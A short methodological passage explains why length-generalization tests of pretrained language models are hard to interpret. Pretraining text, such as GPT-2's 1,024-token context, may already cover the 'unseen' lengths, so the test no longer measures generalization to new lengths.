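A length generalization test needs a known range of training lengths, and a pretrained model has no clear one. Its training data may include long binary strings, worked parity problems or code that checks brackets, so a model that succeeds at 1,000 symbols could be handling lengths it saw in training. Veitsman and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining data of their models, and they note that training on longer contexts should make any failure appear at greater lengths.

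Fine-tuning on short strings limits the length of the new examples, but not of the text a model saw in pretraining. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, so its failures between 101 and 200 tokens occurred at lengths it had already seen in ordinary text. Pretraining on long text evidently did not teach the missing rule, but it might have contributed to the successes.

Tests that fix the length and vary only the content avoid some of this difficulty, but a pretrained model may still have seen some kinds of strings more often than others.
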